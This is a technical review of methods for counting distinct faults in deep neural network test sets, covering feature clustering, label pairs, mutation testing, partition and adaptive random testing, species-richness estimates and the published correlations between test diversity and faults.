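Suppose a programmer picks 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at random, declares them failures and clusters them by their VGG-16 features. The resulting "faults" have no cause, but a subset spread widely over the feature space will probably still touch more clusters than one bunched together. An experiment could therefore find that diversity reveals more faults, even though the result reflects the geometry of the feature space rather than the network being tested.

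There are several replies to this objection. The clustering also uses the true and predicted classes, and UMAP transforms the feature space before HDBSCAN clusters the data, so the two measurements are not identical. The retraining check relies on the model's own behaviour, and random "failures" of the kind just described would share no defect for retraining to fix. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also checked for this kind of confounding by clustering the whole test set, including correctly classified images. They found no positive correlation between the number of these clusters in a random sample and the number of faults.

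These replies only partly answer the objection. Retraining on a group of look-alike images with the same correct label would probably help with other images in that group, even if the boundaries between groups were arbitrary. So the check partly tests visual similarity, which VGG-16 measures.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues also argue that a poor estimate of the faults would make the correlation with diversity look weaker than it is. Random errors in the count would have this effect, but errors from the shared features would not, because they would push the diversity score and the fault count in the same direction.

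Using another extractor for the clusters would help somewhat. Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-50 for images, but like VGG-16 it is usually trained on ImageNet, so pictures with similar features in one are likely to have similar features in the other. For Android apps, they took the features from DeepDrebin, a malware detector that is also one of the two models under test. This ties the clusters more closely to that model, but the extractor is no longer separate from it.

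The objection applies to comparisons between a method that seeks diversity in these features and one that doesn't. If both methods ignore the features, neither has this advantage.

### Rare faults and the choice of settings

The method loses rare faults because it discards noise. If only two images in the pool fail for a particular reason, they are unlikely to form a cluster, so finding them does not add to a test set's fault count.

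Aghababaeyan and colleagues accept that their count is a minimum, but argue that it covers the common faults, which matter more to testers because they cause more mispredictions. They also argue that the noise is small, at 3% to 9% of the mispredicted test images. The noise could still account for a much larger share of the faults. If every noise image were a separate fault, the 12-layer network would have 243 faults instead of 187, and the SVHN model would have 360 instead of 147.

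This probably lowers the scores of diversity-based methods. Noise images are far from the others in the feature space, so a method that selects for unusual inputs is more likely to choose them, and each one uses up a label without adding to the score. This bias is opposite to the one from shared features, and the published counts don't show which is larger.

The number of clusters also depends on the settings. LeNet-1 makes 27% more errors than LeNet-5 on the MNIST test images but has 61% more clusters. LeNet-1 may have more kinds of fault, but the difference could also come from the settings, which the researchers tuned separately for each model. They defend their choices by pointing to their search through more than 500 combinations, which they judged using two measures of quality and the heatmaps. None of those criteria involves the diversity of test sets, so there is no obvious way the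 choice of settings could have favoured diverse ones. Comparisons between test sets for one model are also safer than comparisons between models, because every set is scored against the same clusters.

Zhang and colleagues' results show how much the choice of tools can matter. For the IMDb reviews, the average of the Silhouette and DBCV scores was 0.92 with RoBERTa as the extractor, 0.43 with ELECTRA and 0.11 with BERT. For Android apps, replacing UMAP with principal component analysis lowered the average from 0.87 to −0.21, and replacing DBSCAN with HDBSCAN lowered it to 0.44. A tester who had picked BERT would have got very different groups of reviews, and so a different list of supposed faults.

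On some data, the clusters are also very coarse. For one of the IMDb models, a selection method found an average of 123 mispredictions per test set, but these fell into only two clusters. A model is unlikely to misjudge 123 film reviews for just two reasons. At least one row of the results is also wrong. It lists an average of 0.25 mispredictions and 14.75 clusters for the same test sets on one Android model, which is impossible because a cluster needs at least one misprediction.

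The model for the road images predicts a steering angle, and its prediction is nearly always slightly off. The tester therefore has to choose how large an error counts as a misprediction, and the number of faults depends on that choice. Zhang and colleagues use 11 thresholds, from 0 to 25 degrees, and average the number of clusters over all of them.

### Counting pairs of labels

A much simpler method is to count the different kinds of misclassification. Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, define a fault's type as the true label together with the predicted one, a definition they credit to Gao and colleagues. A seven that the network classifies as a one has the type 7 → 1. With ten classes, each true label has nine possible wrong predictions, which gives 10 × 9 = 90 possible types.

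This count needs no feature extractor and has no settings, so two laboratories with the same model and the same labels will get the same number. It also avoids the shared-features objection, because it does not depend on what the images look like. If a diverse test set exposes more label pairs as well as more clusters, shared features cannot fully explain the result.

Label pairs are a weak measure of distinct faults because they describe symptoms. If a network classifies both crossed sevens and badly smudged sevens as fours, the errors count as one type, 7 → 4, despite having different causes. If it classifies some crossed sevens as fours and others as ones, a single cause counts as two types. Aghababaeyan and colleagues object that nobody had validated label pairs as a count of distinct faults, and they present their clusters as a finer measure. Their 12-layer network has 187 clusters but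 can have no more than 90 label pairs, so at least one pair must appear in three or more clusters. The retraining check does not settle whether those clusters have different causes or the program has split a single cause.

The number of classes also affects how fine the count is. A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative has only two possible types of fault, and almost any test set with a few errors will expose both. A model with 1,000 classes has 999,000 types, far more than any tester could label. This way of counting doesn't work for a model that predicts a steering angle, because there are no classes to pair.

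Ranking methods by how well they cover label pairs can reverse the order given by their fault detection rates. Rahman and Eisty compared several ways of ordering adversarial images, including their own method and kernel density estimation, which picks images that produce unusual activity inside the network compared with the training data. They scored each ordering by how quickly it covers the label pairs, as a fraction of the best possible result. For one ResNet-20 network on MNIST, their own method had a fault detection rate of 0.95 and a label-pair score of 0.39, while kernel density estimation had 0.18 and 0.95.

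This is probably because their fault detection rate appears to count each misclassified image as a fault. Their method finds more errors than kernel density estimation, but of fewer kinds. The exact values may be unreliable, because the same experiments include a fault detection rate of 1.06 and label-pair scores of up to 1.04, and neither measure can exceed 1.

### Planting defects with DeepCrime

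Clusters and label pairs are both attempts to infer the causes of failures. Mutation testing starts instead with a known cause, the defect that researchers plant in each mutant. The score is the number of mutants that a test set kills.

The tool DeepCrime makes mutants by imitating mistakes developers have made in real projects. It changes the training data or the training program and then trains a new network. For example, it can delete or mislabel some of the training images, or set a poor learning rate (the number that controls how far the weights move at each training step).

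Training involves chance, so two networks trained in the same way will differ slightly even without a defect. To decide whether a test set kills a mutant, DeepCrime therefore trains several copies of the original and several of the mutant, runs the test set on all of them and compares the accuracies. The test set kills the mutant if the difference is statistically significant and large enough to matter. For example, the mutant is killed if the originals score between 94% and 96% and the mutants between 88% and 90%, but survives if both groups score about 95%.

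All this training takes a lot of computation. For that reason, Rahman and Eisty, who rank inputs using mutants of a small stand-in for the model under test, ruled out changing the training data or program. They altered the finished network instead, for example by adding random noise to its weights. One change they tried, shuffling the weights, produced mutants that behaved almost exactly like the original. Such mutants are useless for scoring because no reasonable test set could kill them.

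With DeepCrime, the cause of a failure is known, and the score does not depend on VGG-16 or a clustering program. But the number of killed mutants is not a count of distinct faults in the usual sense. A network trained on half the data may be slightly worse at everything, so a test set can kill it without containing any particular kind of image. Two mutants that differ only in how many labels are wrong count separately, although most engineers would call them one defect.

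The planted defects also differ from those the model under test already has. If that model misreads crossed sevens, a test set could kill every mutant without including any crossed sevens.

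## What theory says about spreading tests out

If testers knew how likely a random input was to expose each fault, they could calculate how many distinct faults different ways of choosing tests would find on average. Testers don't know these probabilities in practice, but the calculation shows where diversity could help and by how much.

### The expected number of distinct faults

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that an input drawn at random from the test pool exposes fault *i*. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*ᵢ, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. At least one of them therefore finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ, and the expected number of faults found is the sum over all the faults:

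E(faults found) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ]

The sum is correct even if some inputs expose two faults, because expected values add up whether or not the events are related.

Suppose a model has ten faults and we can label 100 tests. One fault is misreading crossed sevens. These misread sevens make up 5% of the pool, so a random test reveals that fault with probability 0.05. It reveals each of the other nine with probability 0.001. A hundred random tests find the crossed-seven fault with probability 0.994 but each of the others with probability only 0.095, so they find 0.994 + 9 × 0.095 = 1.85 faults on average.

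Now suppose the tester sorts the pool into 100 groups of similar inputs, called strata, each with 1% of the pool, and draws one test from each. The misread crossed sevens fill five strata completely, so the tester is certain to find them. Each small fault lies within its own stratum and takes up a tenth of it, so the single test there finds the fault with probability 0.1. The expected number of faults found is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, a gain of 0.05.

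Two other methods label only inputs that the model gets wrong. One draws them at random, so it picks a crossed seven 85% of the time. The other has already found the crossed sevens and picks only those.

| How the 100 tests are chosen | Expected mispredictions | Expected distinct faults |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the pool | 5.9 | 1.85 |
| One from each of 100 strata | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| At random from the mispredicted inputs | 100 | 8.4 |
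| Only from the largest fault | 100 | 1 |

Every test fails under both of the last two methods, but one finds eight times as many faults as the other. Diversity helps most when a method searches for failures but keeps finding the same one. Partly for this reason, *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds a novelty reward to a search for crashes.

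Diversity can help more when fewer inputs are labelled. With 20 labels instead of 100, drawing mispredicted inputs at random finds about 3.6 faults, whereas a method that never repeated a fault would find all ten with its first ten labels.

### Why proportional spreading gains little

The strata in this example are ideal, and 1.9 is the most that any such scheme can achieve. If every input has the same chance of selection, the *n* tests hit a fault *np* times on average, and the probability of at least one hit cannot exceed that average. For a small fault, the limit is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and random testing already reaches 0.095. Spreading tests out only saves the labels that random testing uses on repeat hits on the same fault, but random tests rarely hit a rare fault twice.

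The gain is largest when *np* is 1. With ten faults of probability 0.01 each, 100 random tests find 6.3 on average, while one test in each of 100 equally likely strata finds all ten if each fault exactly fills a stratum. Few faults would match the strata exactly. If each fault were split evenly between two strata, the stratified tests would find 7.5 on average, and if each were split evenly among four, they would find 6.8.

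Most of the fault clusters that Aghababaeyan and colleagues found are too small for spreading tests out to help much. Their 12-layer CIFAR-10 network has 187 clusters containing 1,651 of the 10,000 test images, or about nine images each. If all the clusters were that size, 100 random images would expose an average of 15.8 clusters, and no proportional scheme could average more than 16.5. Unequal sizes would widen the gap, because random tests would hit the big clusters repeatedly.

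Measures such as geometric diversity, however, favour unusual inputs, so a set chosen with them will probably contain more inputs from sparse regions of the feature space than a random sample would. Suppose the tester divides the feature space into 100 regions of equal volume and takes one test from each, however many inputs the region holds. Each small fault takes up half of a sparse region that contains 0.2% of the pool, and the misread crossed sevens fill one region. The tester then expects to find 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 faults, three times as many as with random testing.

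The same scheme does badly if the small faults lie in crowded regions. If each is in a region with 10% of the pool, one test there finds it with probability 0.01, and the expected total drops to 1.09. The benefit of spreading tests out therefore depends on where the model fails. It is reasonable to expect failures in sparse regions, because the network has seen few training examples from them. But networks also confuse similar classes, and many inputs may lie near the border between fours and nines.

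### Partition testing

Researchers had a similar debate about conventional software. Partition testing divides a program's possible inputs into groups, for example by the feature they use, and takes some tests from each. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, recount that simulations by Duran and Ntafos in 1984 found partition testing only slightly better than random testing, and that the effort of dividing up the inputs could cancel the advantage. These results challenged the view that partition testing was obviously better. A 1979 textbook had called random testing "probably the poorest" method.

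Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, showed that partition testing does well when failing inputs make up most of one group, and can be worse than random testing when they don't. Suppose 8 of 1,000 inputs make a program fail, and the tester can run only two tests. Two random tests catch a failure with probability 1.6%. If the tester instead takes one test from a group of 10 inputs and one from a group of 990, the probability is 80% when all eight failing inputs are in the small group and 0.8% when they are all in the large one.

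Partition testing divides a program's inputs into groups and tests each group. Weyuker and Jeng proved that it is at least as likely as random testing to catch a failure if the groups are the same size and each gets the same number of tests. *On the relationship between partition and random testing* (Chen and Yu, 1994) extended their results and led to a more general rule that the guarantee holds for groups of any size if the number of tests in each group is proportional to its size. Chen and Yu later proved that no other allocation guarantees this for every program.

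Taking one random test from each half of the inputs is more likely to find a failure than taking two random tests from the whole set, provided the halves have different failure rates. Suppose 25% of inputs fail. Two random tests from the whole set both miss with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. If all the failures are in one half, 50% of the inputs in that half fail and none in the other do, so two tests, one from each half, both miss with probability 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. For the same average failure rate, this product is always lower when the two rates are unequal.

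The argument also works for one fault at a time. If the tester treats only the inputs that expose fault *i* as failures, proportional sampling is at least as likely as random testing to find that fault. Adding these probabilities over all faults shows that proportional sampling finds at least as many distinct faults on average, wherever they lie. The equal-volume scheme has no such guarantee, which is why it could fall from 5.5 faults to 1.09.

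The safe method also gains little in practice. In an experiment that Chen, Tse and Yu describe, researchers took published programs with planted errors, divided each program's inputs into as many equal groups as there were tests, and drew one test from each group. This method was on average 7.5% more likely than random testing to catch a failure. The improvement ranged from statistically insignificant to 27%.

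Ntafos argued in 1998 that proportional allocation makes partition testing imitate random testing, increasingly so as the number of tests grows. Chen, Tse and Yu replied that partition testing guarantees at least one test in every group, including tiny ones that random tests would probably miss. This is a fair point, but the guarantee departs from strict proportionality, because one test is usually more than a tiny group's proportional share. Nair, James and colleagues also defended partition testing in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998), arguing that some earlier conclusions about its ineffectiveness were wrong.

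Most of this work measures either the probability of at least one failure or the expected number of failures, and neither measure distinguishes one fault from another. *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement* (Leung, Tse and colleagues, 2000) proposed counting distinct failures, but it defines them as different failing inputs, so ten crossed sevens would still count as ten distinct failures. It also describes "follow-the-crowd" strategies, which put more tests where the failure rate is higher and are at least as good as random testing by the usual measures. In the example with ten faults, the extreme version would put all 100 tests into the five strata of crossed sevens and find only one fault.

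### Adaptive random testing

Adaptive random testing spreads tests out without dividing the inputs into groups. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) describes the original version. The tester runs one random test, then generates several random candidates and measures the distance from each candidate to the nearest test already run. The tester runs the candidate with the largest distance, discards the rest, and generates new candidates.

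The method assumes that failing inputs lie close together. If they do, the inputs near a test that passed will probably pass too, so the next test should be far from it. Several studies of numerical programs support this assumption. For example, Bishop found in 1993 that nearly every fault in control functions for nuclear reactors caused failures in one connected region of inputs.

Chen and colleagues report that on most of 12 numerical programs with planted errors, adaptive random testing needed 30% to 50% fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure. The reduction was negligible on three programs whose failing inputs were scattered.

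Chen and Merkel showed in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008) that adaptive random testing comes close to the best possible result. Suppose the failing inputs form one region covering 1% of the input space, and the tester knows its size, shape and orientation but not its position. The best plan is a grid of about 100 tests, spaced so that one must land in the region. The tester hits it after about 50 tests on average, whereas random testing takes 100. No method can save more than half of the tests without information about where the failures are, and adaptive random testing uses less information about the region than this tester has.

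Reaching the first failure sooner is a modest benefit when a model has many faults. In the example above, random testing produces its first misprediction after about 17 tests, and 85% of the time that misprediction is a crossed seven. If that number of tests were halved, testers would usually find a crossed seven after eight or nine tests instead.

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, criticized the method after trying it on 3,727 mutated programs with nearly ten trillion tests. They argued that earlier studies had used programs with unreasonably high failure rates and had ignored the time spent calculating distances. On a small program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. Even with a small, fixed number of tests, where calculation time matters less, adaptive random testing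 was only slightly more likely to catch a failure.

Meyer (2011), in *Testing insights*, refused to draw conclusions from artificially injected faults and argued for testing real software that contains its programmers' own mistakes. His objection applies equally to the 12 programs on which the method had looked good. Barus, Chen and colleagues addressed the complaint about time in *A Cost-Effective Random Testing Method for Programs with Non-Numeric Inputs*, with a version whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of tests.

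### What carries over to neural networks

The time needed to calculate distances matters much less here than in Arcuri and Briand's study, which compared running times for programs whose outputs a computer could check automatically. With ten candidates at each step, choosing 100 tests takes 49,500 distance calculations. A computer can finish these in seconds once it has the feature vectors, while labelling 100 X-rays takes far longer.

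High failure rates are also normal for neural networks. If a model gets 12% of its images wrong, 20 random images will include at least one error 92% of the time. Because a first failure is so easy to find, the classical results about finding it matter less than the formula for distinct faults, most of which are individually rare.

Some evidence suggests that failing inputs are close together. De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2026), in *TOPOMAP*, grouped inputs by their features and tested which groups killed mutants made with DeepCrime. On road images for a model that predicts steering angles, between one and five clusters were enough to kill each mutant, and some of these clusters were neighbours. A selection of 9% of the data killed mutants with certainty when drawn from the right clusters, and with a probability of 65% when drawn at random. The comparison shows that the useful inputs are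 concentrated, but De Vita and colleagues combined clusters according to which mutants they killed, and a tester without labels would not know which clusters to choose. The defects were also planted, and a model's own faults may be more scattered.

The distance measure is a less certain part of the analogy. Chen and colleagues say that a small distance should mean that two inputs are likely to fail in the same way. For a simple object recogniser, they suggest counting how many of three properties differ: base colour, shape, and whether the object is larger than a cubic metre. This count is well founded because only these properties affect the program's behaviour. Nobody has such a list for a trained network. VGG-16 features are a substitute, but if they are unrelated to how the model fails, spreading tests across them is no better than random testing and takes longer.

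The classical results assume that the tester has no idea which inputs will fail, but the Gini score gives information about this. Chen and Merkel's limit therefore does not apply to methods that use the score, and neither does the argument that only proportional allocation is safe. A misleading score could still make the results worse than those of random selection. Later experiments compare such methods directly with random selection.

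### Estimating the faults not yet found

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method from ecology to estimate how many faults testing has not yet found. Ecologists use it to estimate how many species live in a forest from a sample of its animals. A test is like a captured animal, and the fault it exposes is like a species. Common species would turn up in almost any sample, so ecologists estimate how many are still missing from the species seen only once or twice.

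The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking Enigma codes, gives the probability that the next random test will expose a new fault:

probability of a new fault ≈ *f*₁ ÷ *n*

where *f*₁ is the number of faults seen exactly once in *n* tests. If 200 random tests expose four faults once each and two faults several times, the next test has about a 2% chance of revealing a seventh. A second formula, called Chao1, estimates the total number of faults. It also uses *f*₂, the number seen exactly twice, and S, the number found so far:

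total ≈ S + ((*n* − 1) ÷ *n*) × *f*₁² ÷ (2*f*₂)

Böhme tried both on a program that decodes images, using AFL, a tool that generates test files by making random changes to existing ones. Each path through the program's code counted as a "species". After 12 hours and 63.6 million tests, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice. Chao1 puts the total at about 6,370 from these counts. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. The earlier estimate was about 18% too high, even with tens of millions of tests.

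Labelling budgets are far smaller. In the example with ten faults, about 40% of random samples of 100 contain none of the nine small faults. The only failures in those samples are several crossed sevens, so the Good-Turing estimate is almost always zero, although nine faults remain undiscovered.

In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) use an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, three of which appear only once. The estimated chance that another answer would have a new meaning is therefore 3 ÷ 15 = 20%, close to the 21% that they assume to be true, but one more or one fewer meaning seen once would change the estimate by nearly seven percentage points. They propose a correction that moves the estimate towards 50% when meanings seen once make up a large share of the evidence. This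 makes the estimate steadier but cannot supply the missing observations.

Both formulas also assume that the probability of hitting each fault stays the same throughout testing. AFL breaks this assumption because it builds new tests from earlier successes, though Böhme found that the estimates still worked reasonably well on six programs. Selecting for diversity breaks it more directly. A perfect diverse method would find each of the ten faults exactly once in its first ten failures, so *f*₁ would be 10 and the formula would predict many more faults when none were left. A tester who wants the estimate should choose some of the tests at random.

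In practice, the tester also has to decide whether two mispredictions have the same cause, and a handful of failures is too few for a clustering program to sort reliably.

### Deciding when to stop

Shen and colleagues' stopping rule depends on the chance that the next label exposes an error, which AdaStop estimates as the share of the last 20 labels that exposed one. AdaStop labels the inputs with the highest Gini scores first and stops when that share falls below the break-even threshold, which is 5% when a label costs $1 and an error costs $20. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, it labelled 23.5% of the pool and found 79% of the model's errors.

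Every threshold from 1% to 5% gave the same stopping point, which Shen and colleagues attribute to sharp drops in the error rate. A simpler explanation is the window size. One error in 20 predictions is exactly 5%, so at all these thresholds the method stops only after 20 correct predictions in a row. In this case, waiting for 50 in a row found 90% of the errors and raised the net value from $16,552 to $18,272.

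AdaStop assigns every error the same value, which can keep a tester labelling long after new faults have become rare. In the example with ten faults, 5.9% of random tests expose an error, so each $1 label returns $1.18 on average and labelling is always worthwhile. If only new faults are worth $20, the return per label is about 17 cents after 100 tests. A tester could stop based on new faults by replacing the error rate with *f*₁ ÷ *n*, but with so few labels this estimate would often be zero, ending the search while all nine small faults were still undiscovered.

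## Correlations between diversity and faults in random test sets

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested directly whether more diverse test sets expose more faults. They drew hundreds of random test sets, measured the diversity of each and counted the fault clusters it covered. For every model they tried, more diverse sets tended to expose more faults, but the tendency was weak, and they had not chosen any of the sets for diversity.

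### The experiment

The researchers used six combinations of model and dataset: LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 on MNIST digits, LeNet-4 on Fashion-MNIST clothing, LeNet-5 on SVHN house numbers, and a 12-layer network and ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 photographs. For each combination, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes (100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000 images). This gave 30 configurations and 1,800 test sets.

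In each configuration they calculated the Spearman correlation between diversity and the number of faults. This statistic compares rankings. The researcher ranks the sets by diversity, ranks them again by faults, and takes the difference *d* between each set's two ranks. For *n* sets without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose five sets, listed from least to most diverse, expose 17, 15, 14, 16 and 19 faults. Their fault ranks are 4, 2, 1, 3 and 5, the squared differences add up to 14, and ρ is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. The most diverse set exposes the most faults, but the least diverse set exposes the second most, which lowers ρ.

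Aghababaeyan (2024), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability*, a doctoral thesis, lists the coefficients for geometric diversity in all 30 configurations:

| Model and images | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| LeNet-4, Fashion-MNIST | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
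| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| LeNet-5, SVHN | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

(The thesis labels the last row as a second set of Fashion-MNIST results, but its summary of significant correlations shows that the row belongs to SVHN.)

All 30 correlations are positive and statistically significant, meaning that unrelated rankings would produce a coefficient this far from zero at most 5% of the time. With 60 test sets, the threshold for significance is a coefficient of about 0.25, and three results are right at that threshold. The standard-deviation measure reached significance in only ten configurations.

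### How strong is a correlation of 0.3?

Squaring the correlation coefficient gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. At a coefficient of 0.3, geometric diversity accounts for 9% of the variation in fault ranks. If a tester picks two random sets of the same size, the more diverse one will expose more faults about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if diversity and faults were unrelated.

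The effect is also small when measured in faults. If the 12-layer network's fault clusters were all the same size, random sets of 100 images would expose 15.8 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. At a correlation of 0.3, a set whose diversity is one standard deviation above average would expose roughly one extra fault (0.3 × 3.5). A tester who drew 60 random sets and labelled only the most diverse one could expect to find about 2.5 extra faults. This would still be worth doing, because measuring diversity takes seconds and the tester labels 100 images either way.

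Each coefficient is also imprecise. For a correlation of 0.3 across 60 sets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.51, so the result from a single configuration is consistent with either a negligible relationship or a fairly strong one. Thirty results in the same direction are much better evidence that the relationship is real.

The published correlation coefficients, however, vary less than expected by chance. Even if the true correlation were 0.3 everywhere, coefficients each calculated from 60 test sets would have a standard deviation of about 0.12. The published coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.04. About ten of the 30 should also have fallen below the significance threshold by chance. The researchers may have used the same random sets for both MNIST networks and for both CIFAR-10 networks, which would make those results more similar, but this probably explains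 only part of the similarity. They have put their samples online, so others could recalculate the coefficients and compare them with results from newly drawn sets.

### Comparison with coverage measures

Aghababaeyan and colleagues scored the same random sets with seven coverage measures based on the internal activity of the model under test. Five record which neurons the tests activate and how strongly. The other two use surprise adequacy, the distance between the model's internal response to an input and its responses to training data. They divide the range of surprise values into intervals and calculate the share of intervals that contain at least one test. The last column of the table averages the published coefficients over all 30 configurations.

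| Measure | What raises the score | Significant positive correlations, out of 30 | Average coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | Feature vectors that span a larger volume | 30 | 0.31 |
| Standard deviation | Features that vary more around their averages | 10 | 0.19 |
| K-multisection neuron coverage | Reaching more of the 1,000 sections of each neuron's usual output range | 5 | 0.13 |
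| Top-k neuron coverage | More neurons that rank among the three most active in their layer for some test | 4 | 0.13 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | Filling more intervals of surprise, measured by how probable a response is | 3 | 0.11 |
| Neuron coverage | More neurons above the activation threshold | 2 | 0.07 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | More outputs above or below the range seen in training | 2 | 0.07 |
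| Strong neuron activation coverage | More outputs above that range | 2 | 0.06 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | Filling more intervals of surprise, measured by distance | 0 | 0.02 |

Counting significant results exaggerates the gaps between the measures. Geometric diversity has three times as many significant results as standard deviation, but its average correlation coefficient is only about 1.6 times as high. A measure will usually fail the significance test if its true correlation is slightly below the threshold and pass if it is slightly above.

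Some of the seven coverage measures probably do have a slight positive relationship with faults, though it is too weak to be much use in choosing tests. Of their 210 correlations, 18 are positive and significant, and three are negative and significant. If none of the measures were related to faults, about five correlations would be positive and significant by chance.

Two of the counts of significant results may be one too low. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, the published tables list a coefficient of 0.30 with a p-value of 0.33 for distance-based surprise coverage at 400 images, and a coefficient of 0.28 with a p-value of 0.83 for likelihood-based surprise coverage at 100 images. With 60 sets, coefficients of that size have p-values of about 0.02 and 0.03. If the coefficients are right and the p-values are misprints, the distance-based measure has one significant result instead of none, and the likelihood-based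 measure has four instead of three. Geometric diversity would still have far more than either.

The comparison also favours geometric diversity because both it and the fault clusters use VGG-16 features, while the coverage measures do not. Counting faults by pairs of true and predicted labels, instead of by cluster, would make the comparison fairer.

Even so, the poor results for coverage agree with earlier work. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite studies that found no strong correlation between coverage and the number of errors on unaltered images. The researchers who proposed the coverage measures had mostly validated them with adversarial images, which raise coverage and also cause errors. Mixing such images into a test set can therefore make coverage appear to predict errors even if it does not do so for unaltered images. In a 2025 review of 89 papers on coverage-guided testing, Guo and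 colleagues still list the relationship between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

### Why the size of the sets matters

Every correlation in this experiment compares test sets of the same size. If the sizes had varied, almost any measure that grows with the number of tests would have appeared to predict faults well. With equal clusters, 100 random images would expose about 16 of the 12-layer network's faults and 1,000 would expose about 110. The larger set would also activate more neurons and fill more intervals of surprise, whether or not doing so helps to find faults.

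This probably explains an apparent contradiction with Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023), who estimated faults with the same clustering method in *TEASMA*. To predict what share of a model's faults a test set would expose, they drew subsets of the training images, starting small and changing the size until the subsets ranged from exposing almost no faults to exposing almost all of them. They then fitted a curve for each model and used it to predict the results for other sets. Predictions from distance-based surprise coverage, which has no significant correlations with faults when the size is fixed, accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the actual shares.

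The curves can help an engineer judge whether a test set is big enough, but the fixed-size result is the relevant one for an engineer who can afford exactly 200 labels and must choose which 200 images to label. Researchers who study ordinary software also check for the effect of test-set size. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026), a replication study, reports how both the number of tests and coverage correlate with the bugs found.

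### Diversity and the misprediction rate

In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between diversity and the misprediction rate. They suspected that redundant errors had obscured the relationship. They did not report the coefficients.

For small test sets, the missing correlation is hard to reconcile with the main result. A random set of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains an average of 16.5 clustered mispredictions by the 12-layer network. If the clusters are equal in size, those mispredictions come from an average of 15.8 different clusters, so fewer than one repeats a cluster already in the set. Even if the ten largest clusters held half of the clustered mispredictions, the average set would still include 13.7 clusters. The number of faults in such a set is therefore almost the same as the number of mispredictions, and a measure that correlates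 with one should correlate about equally with the other.

The discrepancy may come partly from the significance threshold, which is about 0.25 for an experiment with 60 sets. If the true correlation with mispredictions were 0.28, such an experiment would find no significant correlation about four times in ten. The correlation can therefore be significant for faults but not for mispredictions even when the two coefficients are nearly identical.

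The correlation at 100 images is little evidence about whether diversity helps a tester avoid finding the same fault twice, because there are so few repeats. It more likely means that diverse sets contain slightly more errors. Unusual images make a set more diverse, and a network is more likely to get them wrong.

Repeats are more common in larger sets. Among 1,000 images there would be about 165 clustered mispredictions from about 110 clusters, so a third of these errors would be repeats. If diversity worked by preventing repeats, the correlation should be stronger at this size, but the average over the six models is 0.30 for sets of both 100 and 1,000. The comparison is rough, partly because the diversity scores for sets of 1,000 have to come from a different layer of VGG-16. A better test would compare sets with the same number of mispredictions and check whether the more diverse ones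 still expose more faults.

### Covering ordinary clusters

The correlation could also reflect how the images are distributed rather than the model's faults, if diverse sets include images from more clusters of every kind.

To check this, Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered the whole test set, correct predictions included, and correlated the number of these data clusters that each random set covered with the number of faults:

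| Model and images | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 0.17 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | −0.27 | 0.04 | −0.002 | −0.10 |

Only one of the eight correlations is significant, and it has the wrong sign (−0.27). The researchers conclude that there is no confounding factor and that the result strengthens the case for a causal link.

That conclusion goes too far because the check covers only two of the six combinations and one possible confounder. Unusual images that are also difficult could still raise both diversity and the number of faults without covering more data clusters. The researchers also infer that correct predictions and mispredictions generally lie in separate clusters, but two unrelated counts cannot establish where the mispredicted images are.

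In these eight comparisons, test sets that covered more data clusters did not find more faults. Cluster coverage is a simple form of region coverage, so this result counts against one of the main arguments for diverse testing, that a set which reaches more regions should find more faults. The link between geometric diversity and faults does not seem to come from diverse sets covering more of the natural groups in the data.

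This evidence against region coverage is limited. HDBSCAN produces clusters that can differ greatly in size, whereas a tester could divide the space into many small regions of equal size. If the clustering produced only a few large groups, almost every random set would cover all of them, leaving little variation in coverage to correlate with anything. With 60 sets, a coefficient of 0.17 is also compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.4.

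### From random sets to selected ones

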